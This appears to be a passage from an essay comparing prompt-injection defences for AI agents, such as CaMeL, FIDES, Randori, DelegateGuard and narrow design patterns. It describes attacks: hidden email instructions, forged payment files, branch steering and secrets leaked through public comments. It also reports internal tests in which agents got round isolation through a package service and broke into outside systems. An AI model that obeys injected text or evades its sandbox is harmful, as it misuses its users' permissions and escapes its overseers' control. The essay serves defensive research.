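If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. Willison's earlier design, the dual LLM pattern, had this weakness because it used the two models without labels. CaMeL catches the false address at the fourth step, because its label shows that it came from the email.

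CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, since holding a labelled value doesn't grant access to anything. They do record where a value came from. Tymshare's operating system had no such record for the file name when the compiler opened BILL.

### What CaMeL costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo in 2025. In one, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment as directed in a document, which the attacker had written. CaMeL's designers consider this outside the threats it addresses. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the drop in completed tasks in the original tests as comparatively modest.

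Later reruns found a much larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching on its policy checks roughly halved the number it completed, to 18 of 48. Every attack failed with the checks on, while some succeeded with them off. The choice of checks and differences between models may therefore explain much of the disagreement about how many tasks CaMeL loses.

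Many of the lost tasks require untrusted information to determine an important action. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the account number has to come from the file, so a policy against untrusted recipients blocks the payment. In one of the reruns without checks, the planning model responded to a task of this kind by writing a program that read a file and had a branch for each tool the file might specify. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the action, which the separate planning model was supposed to prevent.

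Garby and colleagues built an assistant called Randori that restores many of these tasks through endorsement, a step in the plan that treats a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. The planning model adds this step before any untrusted text arrives, so an attacker can't request it. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker had replaced a file of payment instructions. Without endorsement, these attacks fail, but the assistant can't complete the user's task either.

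The headline figure makes the checks look more effective than they were. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan, so planning in advance was enough to stop it. Only the other 47 tested whether the labels worked.

Randori also has computer-checked proofs that its labels follow data correctly. CaMeL had no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. For example, CaMeL updates a value's label only on the branch a program takes. If the program leaves a value unchanged because of a secret, the value can reveal the secret without carrying the secret's label.

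*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. Its policies can cover the order of events, such as a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network before the response team approves. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and shows the planning model which sequence of steps broke the rule, so the model can write a better one. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

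Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each agent uses it. One agent treats a database record as data but includes it in a request to a second agent, whose planning model treats the whole request as trusted instructions. Their fix sends instructions and data separately and hides the data from the second planner. Across their tests, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The fix reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models, which suggests that such designs will lose fewer tasks as planners improve.

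### Labels without a fixed plan

CaMeL's planning model has to write the program before seeing any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after the previous one has run. Information-flow control means labelling data and using the labels to decide where it may go.

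Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both kinds is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that combines them:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows an action with consequences only if trusted data led to it. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

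With only these labels, an assistant would behave much as it does under the privilege-drop rule. Once it had read a stranger's email, its whole context would be untrusted and it could take no further consequential action. FIDES delays this by hiding the email. If a tool result would make the context less trusted or more confidential, the runtime stores it and gives the model only a name for it. If asked to send the three latest emails to a colleague over Slack, the model can pass on that name without reading the messages. If it needs a summary, it can have a quarantined model read the emails and store the answer under another name. The policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

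The method stops working when the next step depends on what the hidden text contains. If a user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the model has to read the list to know which tools to use. If strangers can add to the list, the policy blocks the resulting tool calls. FIDES partly solves this by restricting the quarantined model to a limited response, such as yes or no. A policy may allow an action based on a yes-or-no response because the stranger controls only one bit of information.

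One bit can still matter a great deal if it determines whether a payment goes out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related attack on fixed plans, called branch steering, in which false information makes the program take a branch that is valid but wrong for the situation. The attacker adds no new step, so checking the plan's structure does not detect the attack.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without them, attacks succeeded as they did against the other designs, so hiding text from the model was not enough without enforcement. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic assistant under the same enforcement, and using o1, an early reasoning model, it completed 16% more. With no enforcement, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Both models are old, and the larger gain with the stronger one fits what Peters-Gill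 and colleagues later found for CaMeL.

### Narrower assistants

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they look for narrower assistants that can, and describe six designs. In each design, once the model has read text from outsiders, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

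| Pattern | Limit on the model | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | Commits to its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Reads each document in isolation and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
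| Dual LLM | Plans without seeing outside text, which a model with no tools reads | Alter what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | Writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Alter values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Loses sight of the user's prompt before writing up the results | Influence the query made before the prompt disappears |

The table's rows are in rough order of flexibility, except the last, which deals with hostile prompts from users. A shop's chatbot can work well as an action selector, because customers want only a handful of things, such as a link to their last order. An assistant that finds this month's invoices can use map-reduce. At worst, a hostile file is misclassified as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake one.

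Email is harder to secure. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan fixes the recipient, but text in a calendar entry can still change the message. If she asks it to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, the attacker may be the sender. The recipient is then correct, but the email could get the assistant to collect extra confidential information and hide it in the reply. FIDES's confidentiality labels could block that, but they would also block an honest reply if the sender had no prior right to the information. Someone has to decide what to release, and the user may not know what the reply contains.

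### Capabilities for delegated work

DelegateGuard, the prototype by Tran-Truong and colleagues that treats memory as a destination needing permission, is closer to Hardy's solution. When a user starts a task, trusted software issues an unforgeable capability that specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go and how many levels of delegation are allowed. An agent that delegates part of the work can narrow the capability it passes on but cannot broaden it.

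Suppose an assistant summarises a confidential contract and asks another agent to format the summary. The second agent receives a capability that lets it transform the text and return it to the user. If the contract contains an instruction to send the text to an outside website, the agent can't follow it because the capability doesn't include that destination. Having the website's address doesn't let the agent send anything there, just as knowing the name BILL didn't give Tymshare's customer permission to write to that file. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) makes a similar but untested proposal to give an agent access to one specific document instead of the user's whole online drive.

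DelegateGuard blocked all 45 scripted attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues present this as a check that the software follows its own rules, since every attack was a request for something outside the capability. In a more realistic test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could hold conversations, read hostile text and try again after a refusal. Confidential data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. The legitimate tasks still succeeded with DelegateGuard in place.

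All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. The capability allowed the agent to post there, and DelegateGuard doesn't examine what a comment contains. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any check that ignores content. If such a check allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one containing a secret, because everything it examines is the same in both cases.

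In a comparison test, a filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped the leaks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks because they needed to send confidential data to the right people. Combining the filter with the capability might work better. The capability would determine where data may go, and the filter would check only text sent to public destinations. The prototype doesn't yet do this.

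### What these controls leave open

A correct tool call can therefore carry the wrong content. Besides leaking secrets, the assistant could email the right colleague and ask her, in the user's name, to approve something dangerous.

An attacker may not need the assistant to call a tool. ScopeGate places no limits on the text an assistant shows its user, and Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as having no consequences, although they note that a developer could check those too. Suppose a hostile email makes the assistant's summary say that a supplier has changed its bank details. The user may then send the payment to the new account herself, with full authority and through a system that correctly verifies her identity. Software that tracks labels could at least mark the sentence about the bank details as coming from an unknown sender.

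The policy may also be wrong. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the original capability, DelegateGuard worked exactly as before but enforced the mistake, allowing 30 of the 45 attacks. CaMeL's users likewise have to write and maintain its policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permissions system. For open-ended tasks, it is hard even to decide what the policy should be.

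Designers often ask the user to decide doubtful cases, as CaMeL does with an unknown address. The CaMeL paper lists fatigue from repeated approvals among the reasons that prompt injection is "not fully solved". The approval rates for Claude Code support this concern about fatigue. Expertise offers only partial protection. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

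Attention alone isn't enough, either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that many users can't judge a technical command, that checking an email by voice is much harder than on a screen, and that even a careful reader will miss data hidden in invisible characters. Approval is more useful when requests are rare and the user can see what matters. CaMeL's interpreter could show the user Bob's supposed address and that it came from an email, not from the user's contacts. A description written by the model would be less reliable, because the text that misled the model could also have shaped the description. Stack Overflow's article describes a similar problem with confirmations that a model can satisfy by producing the right words.

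### Is the confusion inherent?

David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that developers can't remove the fault as they can remove SQL injection. He advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain use of any tool the model can call. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, which would limit the damage without preventing the confusion, and cites the work on CaMeL and the design patterns.

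*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts from much the same view of the model and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Operating systems run untrusted programs securely by checking what those programs try to do, and an assistant's runtime could treat its model the same way. Explicit rules also have an advantage over training, because tightening a rule never permits something it used to forbid, whereas retraining a model might. When Edelman and colleagues trained a model against imitation tags, it remained just as vulnerable to misleading style.

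A critic could reply that a sufficiently capable model will find a way around the checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses internal tests in which OpenAI's agents ran with some safeguards off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from most of the internet, but they used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around both restrictions, then broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The paper attributes this to incomplete checks, since the service could make requests that the agents could not.

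That explanation fits the case, but it could fit almost any breach, because a breach always means some check was missing or wrong. The argument would be stronger if someone had built a broadly useful assistant with complete checks. The paper acknowledges that building one is difficult and that writing the right policies remains an open problem.

Stack Overflow's article takes a third position, calling Meta's failure "an ordinary engineering gap" and its remedies work that teams already know how to do. This is convincing for Meta, since the missing check was a few lines of conventional code. It is not convincing when a stranger's email gets an assistant to misuse the reader's permissions. The remedies for that case are much less routine, as shown by the number of tasks an assistant can no longer complete under CaMeL.

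One reason to keep training models is that the strictest outside controls have usually made assistants less useful. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), training improved both security and usefulness. On AgentDojo's easiest tasks, it reduced attack success against a small Llama model from 4.24% to 0.91%, and a second stage reduced it to zero. Under attack, the model completed 25% of its users' tasks before training, 32% after the first stage and 28% after the second. However, these were fixed attacks on an old model, and adaptive attackers have broken other defences that scored equally well.

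Training can also help where outside controls have nothing to check. If an assistant has permission to post a public comment, a well-trained model may detect that the comment contains a secret. A model that resists most injections also leaves the runtime fewer bad calls to block and the user fewer warnings to read.

Much of the dispute is therefore between claims about different layers of the system. Meta needed an ownership check, which training could not have replaced. Training makes a model less likely to propose a bad call, and a policy check determines whether the call runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models reduce the burden on other defences. Its argument conflicts with the case for training only if a developer treats a good test score as a reason to omit the checks.

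Disagreement remains over tasks that require an assistant to act on what strangers write. David C would consider giving up some of these tasks, while the systems researchers hope that better policies and more precise labels will make them safe. Randori's two failures are a good test of both positions. The user had asked the assistant to follow payment instructions in a file, and a label could show where the file came from but not whether the bill was genuine. Companies faced forged invoices long before they had assistants, and many check each invoice against an order they placed. Software can make the same check before a payment, whether or not the model treated the file as genuine.
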